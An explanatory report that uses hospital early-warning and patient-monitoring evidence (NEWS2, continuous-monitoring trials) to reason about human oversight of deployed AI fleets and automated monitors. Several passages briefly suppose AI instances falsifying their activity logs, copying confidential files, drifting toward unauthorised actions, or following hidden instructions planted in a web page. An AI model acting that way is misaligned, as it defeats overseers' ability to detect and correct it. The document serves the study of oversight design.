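# What hospital evidence on patient monitoring implies for human oversight of deployed AI

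## How wards watch patients and how people oversee deployed AI

Hospital staff monitor patients by measuring their condition repeatedly, to notice a decline while there is still time to treat it. Human oversight of AI is a much newer practice with a similar aim. People check what deployed AI systems do, and stop or correct them when something goes wrong. In both practices, most cases need no help, and there are too few people to watch every case all the time.

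The scoping review *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* reports 16.4 million UK hospital admissions in 2022–23 and cites estimates that 5% to 10% of inpatients suffer a severe event, such as a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care. Clinicians call the worsening that leads to such events deterioration. A nurse starting a shift does not know which patients will have one of these events. For AI, the equivalent rate depends on the task and on what counts as harm, so each organisation has to measure its own.

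An AI instance is one running copy of an AI system, working on its own task or conversation. A fleet is all the instances that one organisation is running and must oversee. An overseer is a person who examines what instances do and can stop or correct them. A review is a single examination of an instance's work by an overseer.

### The general ward and the intensive care unit

On a general ward, nursing staff take each patient's vital signs, which are pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen. They convert the readings into an early warning score, a number that estimates the patient's risk of deterioration. If the score reaches a set level, they escalate, which means passing the case to someone with more skill or authority. For the worst cases, many hospitals keep a rapid response team with intensive care skills, which treats the patient at the bedside and arranges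 a transfer if needed. Clinicians divide this system into two limbs. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* describes the afferent limb as detecting trouble and calling for help, and the efferent limb as the response.

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports that western hospitals usually check patients' vital signs every four to six hours, with no measurements in between. It cites studies in which researchers fitted surgical patients with continuous monitors and hid the readings from staff. One patient in ten had at least 15 unbroken minutes of very low blood pressure in the first two days after surgery, and four-hourly checks missed these episodes in half of those patients. The checks were worse at detecting low blood oxygen, missing more than 90% of the episodes in which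 it stayed below 90% for a full hour. These figures show how often scheduled checks miss such episodes, but not how often the missed episodes harm patients.

Intensive care closes the gap with continuous monitoring of vital signs and high nurse staffing. The Intensive Care Society's *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* set a UK minimum of one registered nurse for each Level 3 patient (roughly, someone on a ventilator or with several failing organs) and one for every two Level 2 patients, who need less support. They also require a shift leader with no patients of their own to be on duty at all hours. General wards cannot copy this because, according to *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards*, they lack suitable monitoring systems and the staff for continuous surveillance.

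Patients who leave the operating theatre for a ward therefore go from constant measurement to a check every few hours. The trial protocol *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* notes this drop and cites the European Surgical Outcomes Study, which found that 73% of the patients who died in hospital had never entered intensive care. Most of the deaths were therefore among patients who were monitored less closely. Some of these patients were surely beyond help or had chosen not to have more treatment, so the figure does not count preventable deaths.

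### How NEWS2 works

Most UK hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) published it to replace the first version, from 2012. Before 2012, hospitals used various scores that weighted measurements differently, so a nurse who changed hospitals might have to learn a new meaning for the same number. The College mainly wanted a single scale, and it was willing to cut short arguments about the ideal thresholds to get one. NHS England endorses NEWS2, which is still the latest version. It is meant for patients aged 16 and over who are not pregnant.

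Staff take six measurements and give each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal range. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen.

| Input | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
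| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The highest possible total is 20. A second oxygen scale is for patients with a particular form of chronic respiratory failure, whose doctors aim for a saturation of only 88–92%. On that scale, a high saturation adds points if the patient is on oxygen.

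The total then determines how soon staff must check the patient again and who must come. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets out both as follows.

| NEWS2 score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Staff continue routine scoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or escalate |
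| 3 in a single measurement | Every hour | The ward's medical team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer |

The 2017 chart gives no deadlines for the assessments, but the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) does. A competent clinician should come within 60 minutes when a patient newly reaches a score of 5 or 6, and within 30 minutes when a patient newly reaches 7. The guidance also repeats the 2017 rule that patients scoring 7 or more need continuous monitoring, and calls for checks every 30 minutes at first. Half-hourly checks are probably the form of monitoring that a ward without monitored beds can carry out.

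The group that designed the first version of the score required an urgent evaluation for any single 3, because it feared that a patient with one extreme reading and otherwise normal ones would fall below every threshold. Experience with the score then suggested that one extreme value predicts a bad outcome much less specifically than a total of 5 does. In 2017 the College lowered the alert level for a single 3, which had been the same as for a total of 5. A single 3 still calls for hourly checks and a doctor, usually one already working on the ward.

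Suppose a woman two days after bowel surgery is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points). Her oxygen saturation is 94% (1) on room air (0), her systolic blood pressure is 105 (1), her pulse is 112 (2), she is alert (0), and her temperature is 38.5 °C (1). Her total is 7, so staff should call the emergency team.

None of her readings scores 3, so a rule triggered only by a single extreme value would have missed her. This is the College's main objection to such rules. A patient can reach 12 without any extreme reading, with 2 points from each of five measurements and 2 more for being on oxygen. A small difference in one reading can also change the response. If the nurse had counted a pulse of 110 instead of 112, the total would have been 6, and the chart would have called for an urgent assessment instead of an emergency one.

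Now suppose her only abnormal reading at the previous round was a pulse of 95. She scored 1, so her next check was due in four to six hours. If she began to decline ten minutes after the nurse left, the score could not show it until someone measured her vital signs again.

Several rules keep staff from relying too heavily on the score. Concern about a patient overrides a low score. Doctors can set a different trigger for a patient after assessing them, which matters for people whose usual readings fall outside the normal range. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff must treat it as new. If staff can't get a measurement even though the equipment is available and in use, they should respond immediately under the 2020 guidance, because a patient's blood pressure, for example, may be too low to register.

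### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Any score of this kind can miss real problems and raise false alarms, and three measures describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of problems that the score flags beforehand. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Overseers on duty mainly notice positive predictive value, because they do not see the cases that raised no flag.

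In *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, Forster, McKeever and colleagues calculated the measures for about 7,500 admissions to the respiratory wards of Nottingham's hospitals. They calculated NEWS2 scores afterwards from stored readings and checked whether the patient died within 24 hours of each set of readings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged sets per set followed by death |
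|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 87% | 72% | 32 |
| 5 or more, or any single 3 | 89% | 67% | 38 |
| 7 or more | 68% | 90% | 16 |

At a threshold of 5, the score has a sensitivity of 87% but produces 32 flags for each death, because death within a day is rare. The figures imply that it followed about 1% of the observation sets. Out of 10,000 sets, then, about 100 precede a death, and the score flags 87 of those. It also flags 28% of the other 9,900, or roughly 2,770. That makes about 33 flags for every one that precedes a death (the study's count was 32), and a positive predictive value of 3%.

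That 3% is calculated per set of observations, not per patient, so one dying patient may account for several correct flags. A patient whom a doctor reached in time and saved also counts as a false alarm, which makes the score look less useful than it was. These figures cannot show whether scoring patients saves lives.

The same arithmetic applies to AI because it depends only on rates. If one activity log in 10,000 held a real problem, a monitor with the sensitivity and specificity of NEWS2 at a threshold of 5 would send people about 3,200 flags for each real one.

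### How people oversee deployed AI in 2026

Organisations oversee deployed AI in four main ways, often in combination. The most familiar to users is the approval request. A programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, can have it pause for approval before it deletes files, installs a package or sends data elsewhere. Each request is an alarm in the broad sense of any signal meant to draw a person's attention. A request usually appears when the type of action is on a fixed list, so a harmless deletion and a disastrous one can produce the same prompt.

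In sampled review, staff read a portion of the transcripts, the stored records of what instances wrote and did, generally after the work is over. This is a good way to learn how often things go wrong, but it usually comes too late to stop any particular failure. It is more like a hospital's audit of old case notes than a ward round.

Automated monitors are the closest equivalent to the early warning score. A monitor is software, often a second AI model, that reads an AI instance's activity as it happens or shortly afterwards and gives it a score or a flag. Above some threshold, the monitor blocks the action or passes the case to a person. AI developers now use AI systems to monitor their own AI systems this way, and the people overseeing them see little beyond what the monitors pass on. There appears to be no common scale for the scores, so one company can't interpret a score of 0.8 from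 another company's monitor. UK hospitals were in roughly the same position before 2012.

Operators of driverless taxis and delivery robots use remote assistance. A vehicle that cannot handle a situation, such as a lane blocked by roadworks, sends a request to a worker in an operations centre, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. One worker serves several vehicles and need not be watching a vehicle when it sends a request. The method depends on the software detecting that the vehicle is stuck, so the vehicle sends no request when the software is confident but wrong.

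In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that such a change was to be expected. Conventional software waits for instructions, so people oversee it by giving commands. Agents run for long periods and start actions on their own, and Foster holds that people oversee them by allocating attention, which is similar to the job of a nurse in charge of a ward.

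The law has begun to address this, though mostly through rules that take effect later. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many systems one person may watch, or sets a frequency of review or a response time, although NEWS2 sets the last two for hospitals that adopt it.

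These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices and its provisions on AI literacy have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. None of these requires a person to keep watch over a system. A fleet of coding agents inside a software company would normally fall outside the high-risk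 categories even after 2027, so for now the company decides how much work its overseers have.

### The counterparts

The table compares each part of patient monitoring on a hospital ward with its counterpart in human oversight of deployed AI. The last column lists what would have to be true of AI for the hospital evidence about that part to apply.

| On the ward | In the fleet | The pairing needs this to be true |
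|---|---|---|
| Patient | AI instance | Trouble in one case shows in that case's own data |
| Deterioration | Drift towards harmful or unauthorised action | The drift takes long enough for someone to catch it |
| Vital signs | Activity log | The log reflects what the instance is really doing |
| Set of observations | Review | A brief look can reveal trouble |
| Early warning score | Automated monitor's score | The score rises before the harm, not with it |
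| Nurse | Overseer | Many cases and frequent false alarms strain both in similar ways |
| Rapid response team | People able to stop an instance, cut off its access and undo its work | They can act before the damage is complete |
| Intensive care | Step-by-step supervision of one instance | Risk is concentrated in a few instances that staff can identify |

Each row is a hypothesis, and some are more plausible than others. The overseer's row assumes the least, because in both settings a human reads mostly unimportant signals and decides when to disturb a colleague. The rows for deterioration and vital signs assume much more. Physicians have long documented how bodies fail, and patients have no motive to falsify a pulse. AI instances may fail in ways that are less well documented, and they may have a motive to falsify their signals. One row can be wrong while another is right, so evidence about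 tired nurses could apply to overseers even if nothing in an activity log behaves like blood pressure.

Testing the rows separately has a limit. The designers of the first NEWS found that a score is hard to evaluate in isolation, because if patients do badly, the score may have missed them, or it may have flagged them promptly and nobody suitable came. Similarly, an AI company that tests its monitor on recorded logs learns how often the monitor flags a bad action, but not whether a person would have seen the flag, understood it and stopped the instance in time.

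## Whether closer monitoring improves patient outcomes

Researchers have found it hard to show that closer monitoring improves patient outcomes, even though checks every four hours miss many episodes of low blood pressure and low oxygen. The sickest patients are monitored most closely, which distorts simple comparisons, and most randomised trials have been too small to detect a difference in deaths.

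### Why closely watched patients do worse

Asiimwe, Okello and Moore (2014), in *Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality among Adults*, examined the records of 202 patients on a general ward in Uganda with severe sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Staff measured blood pressure about once a day, and a third of the patients died in hospital. Each extra daily blood pressure check was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.5), after adjustment for age, sex, HIV, anaemia and a severity score.

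An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between groups. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Here the whole range is above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The blood pressure cuff is also an unlikely cause. Staff probably checked some patients more often because they were worried about them, and were right to worry. This is confounding by indication, where the reason for giving someone extra attention is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. Adjusting for severity should reduce the problem, but the severity score in Uganda did not predict how often staff checked a patient, while fast breathing on arrival did. Staff were evidently reacting to signs that the score only partly captured, and adjustment can remove only recorded differences.

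The researchers' method of counting checks may have distorted the results further. They divided each patient's total checks by days in hospital. Staff checked patients most at the start of their stay, and half the deaths came within 48 hours, so the averages for patients who died that early cover only the days with the most checks.

Asiimwe and colleagues also considered whether extra checks could have led to harmful treatment, but there were so few checks that they thought too little monitoring was the more likely problem. Patients who breathed fast were checked more often than the others but got no more intravenous fluid. The researchers concluded that staff could tell who was in danger but could not prevent the deaths with the treatments they had.

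Comparing the incident rates of closely and loosely watched AI instances would mislead in the same way. Suppose a company lets 100 instances change live systems and reviews them every hour, while another 900 only draft documents and get a weekly review that prevents nothing. Without review, 10% of the first group and 1% of the second would cause an incident. If hourly review prevents half of the first group's incidents, its rate falls to 5%. That is still five times the rate of the second group, and a manager who compared only these rates might conclude that hourly review was useless or even harmful.

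Another problem is that AI incidents are harder to count than deaths. A hospital knows when a patient dies, however rarely staff checked on them, but a company may never learn that an AI instance copied a confidential file unless someone reads the log. Closer review therefore also raises the number of incidents the company knows about.

Random assignment removes the confounding because how sick a patient seems no longer affects who gets more attention, but this works only if staff leave the assignment alone. In a trial called CoMET, some beds had a display of risk predictions, and clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, rated CoMET at high risk of bias, partly for this reason. If a company tested closer review on randomly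 chosen AI instances, its overseers would be similarly tempted to move the worrying ones into closer review. They must be free to step in, so the analysis should count every instance in the group to which it was first randomly assigned.

### More and fewer checks on low-risk patients

One randomised trial has directly tested how often to check patients who seem well. In *Frequency of Early Warning Score assessment and clinical deterioration in hospitalized patients*, Petersen, Antonsen and Rasmussen (2016) assigned wards at a university hospital to check newly admitted patients every 8 or every 12 hours. All 1,346 patients had an early warning score of 0 or 1 on arrival. After 24 hours, 23% of those checked every 8 hours had a score of 2 or more, compared with 20% of those checked every 12 hours (odds ratio 1.17, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.76).

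The mortality figures are too uncertain to show that the extra check is worthless. Within 30 days, 1.1% of patients died in the 8-hour group (roughly 7 people) and 1.8% in the 12-hour group (roughly 12 people). The odds ratio was 0.60, with a confidence interval of 0.23 to 1.50. At a death rate of 1.8%, that interval corresponds to anything from about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to about 9 more. Most hospitals would gladly add a daily check to save 14 lives in every 1,000, and the trial cannot rule out a benefit of that size. A trial would need roughly 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.8% to 1.1%, and more once the analysis allowed for similarities between patients on the same ward.

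The main outcome, whether a patient's score rose, was also an odd way to test closer monitoring, because a check can prevent a rise only if it leads someone to treat the patient. The two groups differed by only one check a day.

The trial does show fairly well that such patients rarely become very ill within a day. Only 3.4% of one group and 2.2% of the other had a score of 5 or more at 24 hours, and just one patient in each group had a score of 7 or more, so an extra check was unlikely to find serious illness. Briggs, Kostakis and colleagues (2024), in *Safer and more efficient vital signs monitoring protocols*, likewise found that the risk to low-risk patients differed little between 4 and 24 hours after a check.

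Checks also burden patients, most obviously at night. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring* notes that hospitals commonly wake patients every four to five hours however well they are, although no established evidence-based guideline calls for it.

In a randomised trial of 1,930 admissions to a US hospital, Najafi and colleagues tested a way to skip some of these checks. A statistical model predicted whether a patient's readings would stay normal overnight. For half of the admissions, the doctor was notified when the model predicted normal readings and could cancel the night's checks. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the model correctly predicted normal readings 84% of the time and abnormal ones 70% of the time.

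Checks fell from 1.41 to 0.97 a night. Transfers to intensive care were almost identical, with 49 in the group with notices and 47 in the other group. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest numbered 2 and 9 respectively. The researchers had hoped that better sleep would prevent delirium, a sudden state of confusion, but its rate fell only from 13% to 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a rough calculation, the transfer figures are compatible with anything from about two fewer to two more transfers per 100 admissions, so a small harm remains possible. The result applies only to checks that a doctor agreed to drop for a patient the model had classified as stable, so it does not support cutting night-time checks across a whole ward.

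Cohorts without a comparison group are weaker evidence. The review *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* cites a study of 354 stable children who had overnight checks after surgery. At least one reading was abnormal in 62% of them, and 58% of the cases led to some action, usually medication, but only 1.4% of the children went to intensive care. The review concludes that routine night checks are of limited use. That may be right, but all of the children had the checks, so the study can't show how many would have become seriously ill if staff had let them sleep and given no medication.

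### Continuous monitoring on the ward

Continuous monitors pick up trouble early. In *Time to detection of serious adverse events by continuous vital sign monitoring*, Jensen, Eriksen and colleagues (2025) followed 505 patients after major abdominal surgery. Their main analysis covers 142 patients who had a serious complication, a severely abnormal reading and a note that staff suspected a decline. The first such reading came a median of 43 hours before the complication, and the first such note only 13 minutes before it.

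The analysis includes only patients who went on to have a complication. Severely abnormal readings are common after surgery, and many patients who have them recover without trouble. A nurse who saw one could not have known whether a complication would follow, and would have spent some of the 43 hours' warning working out whether the reading mattered.

An early randomised trial by Watkinson and colleagues (2006) found no benefit from continuous monitoring. The trial enrolled about 400 patients at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford whose expected rate of complications was above 5%. Half of them had five vital signs monitored continuously for up to 72 hours. NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, reports that 56% of the monitored patients and 58% of the others had a major event within 96 hours. A major event was an urgent call for staff, a move to a higher level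 of care, a cardiac arrest or death. The odds ratio was 0.94, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.40.

Several features of the trial would have hidden a modest benefit. The researchers sized it to detect a 15% difference in event rates, which is a very large effect for a monitor. Ward staff requested full monitoring for 13 patients in the comparison group, presumably out of concern for them. The software that could have combined the readings into a single alert only recorded them for later analysis. That analysis suggests the alerts would have been of little use anyway, since they would have flagged 63% of the patients who had a major event and 48% of those who did not.

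Rowland, Saha and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*. At their hospital in North Carolina, some wards had wrist-worn monitors that sent alerts to nurses' phones, and others relied on checks every four to eight hours. The researchers used propensity matching to compare 1,329 patients who had continuous monitoring with 1,854 who did not but who were about equally likely to get it, based on their recorded characteristics. Among the matched patients, 5.7% of those without continuous monitoring went to intensive care, compared with 1.9% of those with it. The odds of intensive care or death were 2.79 times as high without continuous monitoring (confidence interval 1.89 to 4.25).

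If monitors alone could cut transfers to intensive care by two thirds, every hospital should buy them. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The researchers could not match patients by diagnosis, because the records were unreliable. They argue that this matters less than it might, since patients went wherever a bed was free.
- Patients counted as continuously monitored only if they wore the device for at least 12 hours. Someone who went to intensive care after six hours could not enter that group, and the paper mentions no such minimum for the other group. This alone would make continuous monitoring look better.
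- Rapid response calls were about equally common in both groups. The researchers think that the teams arrived earlier when patients had monitors. But staff may also have felt able to keep sicker patients on a ward that had monitors, which would reduce transfers without making anyone healthier.
- The difference in deaths was small (0.4% against 0.9%) and could be chance.

Rowland and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result only if it had a risk ratio of at least 2.7 with both the type of monitoring and the outcome. Some diagnoses raise the risk of intensive care by more than that, but they would also have to be far more common on one type of ward than the other, which is less likely if staff really did assign beds by availability. The calculation does not cover bias from the 12-hour rule.

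Khanna and colleagues used the same wrist device at the same hospital in a randomised trial. All the patients wore the monitor, and nurses also took readings by hand every four hours. For a year, two surgical wards alternated every four weeks between showing staff the continuous readings, with alerts sent to their phones, and hiding them. To hide the readings, researchers turned off the screens at the nursing station, covered the wrist displays and disabled all alarms except those for a few extreme values. The analysis covers 798 patients with a raised risk of heart and circulation problems.

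| Outcome | Readings visible (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 90%, median minutes in 48 hours | 70.8 | 103.5 | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |
| Pulse above 110, median minutes in 48 hours | 66.0 | 72.6 | 0.96 (0.87–1.05) |
| Low blood pressure, median minutes in 48 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.94 (0.87–1.01) |
| Rapid response call, patients | 33 | 44 | 0.73 (0.49–1.11) |
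| Transfer to intensive care, patients | 21 | 31 | 0.69 (0.41–1.17) |

Only the time patients spent with low oxygen fell clearly. Low blood pressure was so rare on these wards that monitoring could do little to reduce it. The fall in transfers to intensive care is much smaller than in the matched comparison and could be due to chance. The two studies cover different patients, one on surgical wards and the other on medical wards, but bias may well explain much of the effect in the matched comparison.

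Four patients died in the group with visible readings and seven in the group with hidden readings. The paper reports an adjusted ratio of 0.52 with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.03, which looks far too narrow for 11 deaths. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives an interval of roughly 0.16 to 1.9, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the effect on mortality.

It is also unclear how nurses reduced the time patients spent with low oxygen, because about 55% of patients in each group got extra oxygen. Khanna and colleagues suggest that nurses who received alerts did small things more often, such as repositioning a patient whose airway was partly blocked or encouraging deep breaths. The researchers had planned to measure nurses' responses, but staff did not document them well enough. In a statement reported by HealthDay (2026), Khanna said that continuous wearable monitoring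 "is no longer experimental" and is ready for wider use. Khanna and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they describe the trial as far too small to judge complications and say that nobody yet knows whether half an hour less of low oxygen over two days matters to patients.

### The randomised trials taken together

Yin and colleagues combined the randomised trials in a network meta-analysis, which compares several technologies at once through a shared comparison group, here standard care. They found 28 trials of ward surveillance, but only six met the strict criteria for analysing deaths and six for analysing transfers to intensive care. The table shows the odds ratios against standard care with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

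| Technology | Death | Unplanned transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Alerts or displays based on predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Before the analysis, Yin and colleagues decided that an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 would mean no important difference. Every interval in the table extends past both ends of that range, so each technology could have an important benefit, an important harm or neither. They rated their confidence in all these estimates as very low. The trials were few and often flawed, they differed in their patients and in how staff responded to alerts, and none compared two of the technologies directly.

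Continuous monitoring has the best figures, but they are uncertain. In a separate analysis that pooled 927 patients, the same review found a risk ratio for death of 0.98, practically no difference. The 0.70 in the table may also depend on the doubtful interval for deaths in the North Carolina trial, because the reviewers used adjusted estimates where they could. They calculated that detecting a 20% reduction would take 8,262 patients for deaths and 22,597 for transfers. The trials they could pool for these calculations included 11.2% and 5.2% of those numbers.

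One trial that might have helped answer this question ended early because of Covid-19 restrictions. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports that 39.1% of 230 patients with continuous monitoring had new disability three months after surgery, compared with 43.7% of 517 patients without it. All the monitored patients came from one hospital, so the difference may be due more to the hospital than to the monitoring.

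The number of transfers to intensive care is also hard to interpret as a measure of success. It may fall because staff prevented patients from deteriorating or because they missed the deterioration. In CONCERN, a large trial, unexpected transfers rose while the risk of death fell, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration sooner. An AI company that counts how often overseers stop an instance would have the same difficulty, since the count could rise because of worse behaviour or better oversight.

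### From recording to acting in a fleet of AI instances

Of the studies here, the North Carolina trial most clearly separates the effect of recording readings from the effect of acting on them, because its monitors recorded both groups in the same way. In the group whose readings were hidden from nurses, the monitors recorded a median of 104 minutes of low oxygen per patient over two days, but recording it did not help those patients. The improvement came in the group whose nurses could see the readings and received alerts.

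If a company logs everything its AI instances do, the logs provide oversight only once someone reads them and can intervene. Until then, the company is in the same position as the ward with the covered displays, though the logs are still worth keeping for later investigation.

The trial also shows that much can remain undone even when people get alerts. Nurses had live readings and messages on their phones, but they reduced patients' time with low oxygen by only 14% after adjustment. This applies to AI only if overseers also respond late or incompletely to what they see, which seems likely when they have many other cases. Evidence about nurses' responses has little bearing on automated monitors that can act by themselves. Software can block a command before it runs, whereas a bedside monitor cannot give oxygen.

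An AI company could copy the design of the trial. It would log every instance in full and run the same automated monitor on all of them, but randomly choose which instances' flags reach an overseer immediately. Flags for the most dangerous actions would always go through, like the alarms for extreme readings in the hospital. Afterwards, reviewers would examine a random sample of logs from both groups without knowing which group each instance belonged to. This way, the closely overseen group would not show more incidents just because people were watching it more closely.

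A large fleet would also produce enough cases to detect an effect far sooner than two hospital wards would. If failures were independent, the company would need about 4,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 1% to 0.5%. It would need more if failures were correlated, as they often will be, because instances running the same model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake.

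The evidence on low-risk patients suggests that extra reviews of low-risk AI instances may also achieve little, since most would find nothing wrong, but this inference needs stronger assumptions than the one about patients. The hospital studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit even for patients. They also depend on a score that identifies people who will probably still be well many hours later, so a company would have to check that its own risk ratings stay accurate for as long as the gap between reviews. An instance rated low-risk might open a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and start following them within seconds. Reviewing it every 8 hours instead of every 12 would hardly improve the chance of stopping it.

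## How early warning scores estimate risk

An early warning score can identify patients in danger without improving their outcomes. Researchers can check old records to test whether the score ranks patients correctly by risk. They must compare care with and without the score to find out whether patients do better when staff have it. Studies of prediction are far more common than studies of outcomes and have more encouraging results.

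*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital warning tools, describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) that ran a score on 19,116 patients at one US hospital but sent the alerts to a nurse manager only for patients in the intervention group. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, meaning that few patients who avoided both had triggered one. But among patients who met the alert threshold, these events were as common in the intervention group as in the control group.

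### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates patients who deteriorate from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half.

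Suppose six patients have early warning scores of 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the patients with 7 and 3 deteriorate. Pairing each of these two with each of the other four gives eight pairs. The patient with 7 outranks all four and the patient with 3 outranks three of them, so the AUC, which is the share of pairs in the right order, is seven-eighths, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) uses a common grading in which 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent and anything higher is outstanding. The grades do not depend on how rare the outcome is, so a score with an excellent AUC can still produce dozens of false alarms for each real one.

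Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about 10 should deteriorate. Suppose only 5 do, and the model's other predictions are also double the actual rates. Halving every prediction would correct the calibration but not change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a model is well calibrated.

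NEWS2 gives points rather than probabilities, and the same score can correspond to different risks in different settings. Sebat and colleagues cite more than 8 million published observations, in which 1.78% of patients with a NEWS of 5 or more died within 24 hours, compared with 0.06% of those with lower scores. Among their own patients, all ill enough that someone had called a rapid response team, 5.2% of those with a score of 5 or more died within 24 hours.

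Risk also changes over time within one hospital. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on patients in Wigan, England, 6.2% of whom deteriorated. Among patients admitted in the following three months, the rate was 1.9%. Part of the fall may reflect a change in definition, since the researchers counted some emergency operations as deterioration in training but not in testing. Either way, a model that had learned the earlier rate could have predicted about three times as many cases as occurred.

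### Whether NEWS improves outcomes

In *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked for every study that compared patients' outcomes with and without either version of the score. They found 20, only two of which tested NEWS2. Eleven had enough mortality data to be combined, and together they gave an odds ratio for death of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), or about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the score.

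The evidence for this benefit, which would be remarkable for a chart and some training, comes from the weakest studies. Seventeen of the 20 compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, with no comparison group, so their results also include the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime. Many also compared different seasons, such as January to June with July to December. Scott and colleagues could assess the risk of bias in 18 studies, and rated it serious or high in 12, moderate in five and low in one. They rated the certainty of the evidence on mortality as low. Eight of the 20 studies were available only as conference abstracts, and without those the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07), which is compatible with no effect.

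The better comparisons in the review found little evidence of benefit. Hogan and colleagues (2020) studied 13 million UK patients and found an odds ratio for death of 1.00, with an extremely narrow confidence interval. But the hospitals without NEWS used similar scores, so the study shows that NEWS was no better than those scores at preventing deaths, and it cannot show whether using any score prevents deaths. In the United States, Bedoya and colleagues (2019) tested automatic alerts to nurses at a NEWS of 7 or more in two hospitals. Deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care did not clearly fall at either one.

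Only one of the 20 studies was randomised. *The introduction of a rapid response system in acute hospitals* (Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues, 2018) used a stepped-wedge design, in which all hospitals start with usual care and switch to the new system at different times, in random order. The new system combined NEWS with a standard way for nurses to report concerns and an agreed medical response. The analysis covers about 70,000 admissions to 28 wards in seven Belgian hospitals.

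| Outcome | Usual care, per 1,000 admissions | New system, per 1,000 admissions | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected death | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.82 (0.34–1.95) |
| Cardiac arrest with resuscitation | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.71 (0.33–1.52) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.23 (0.91–1.65) |

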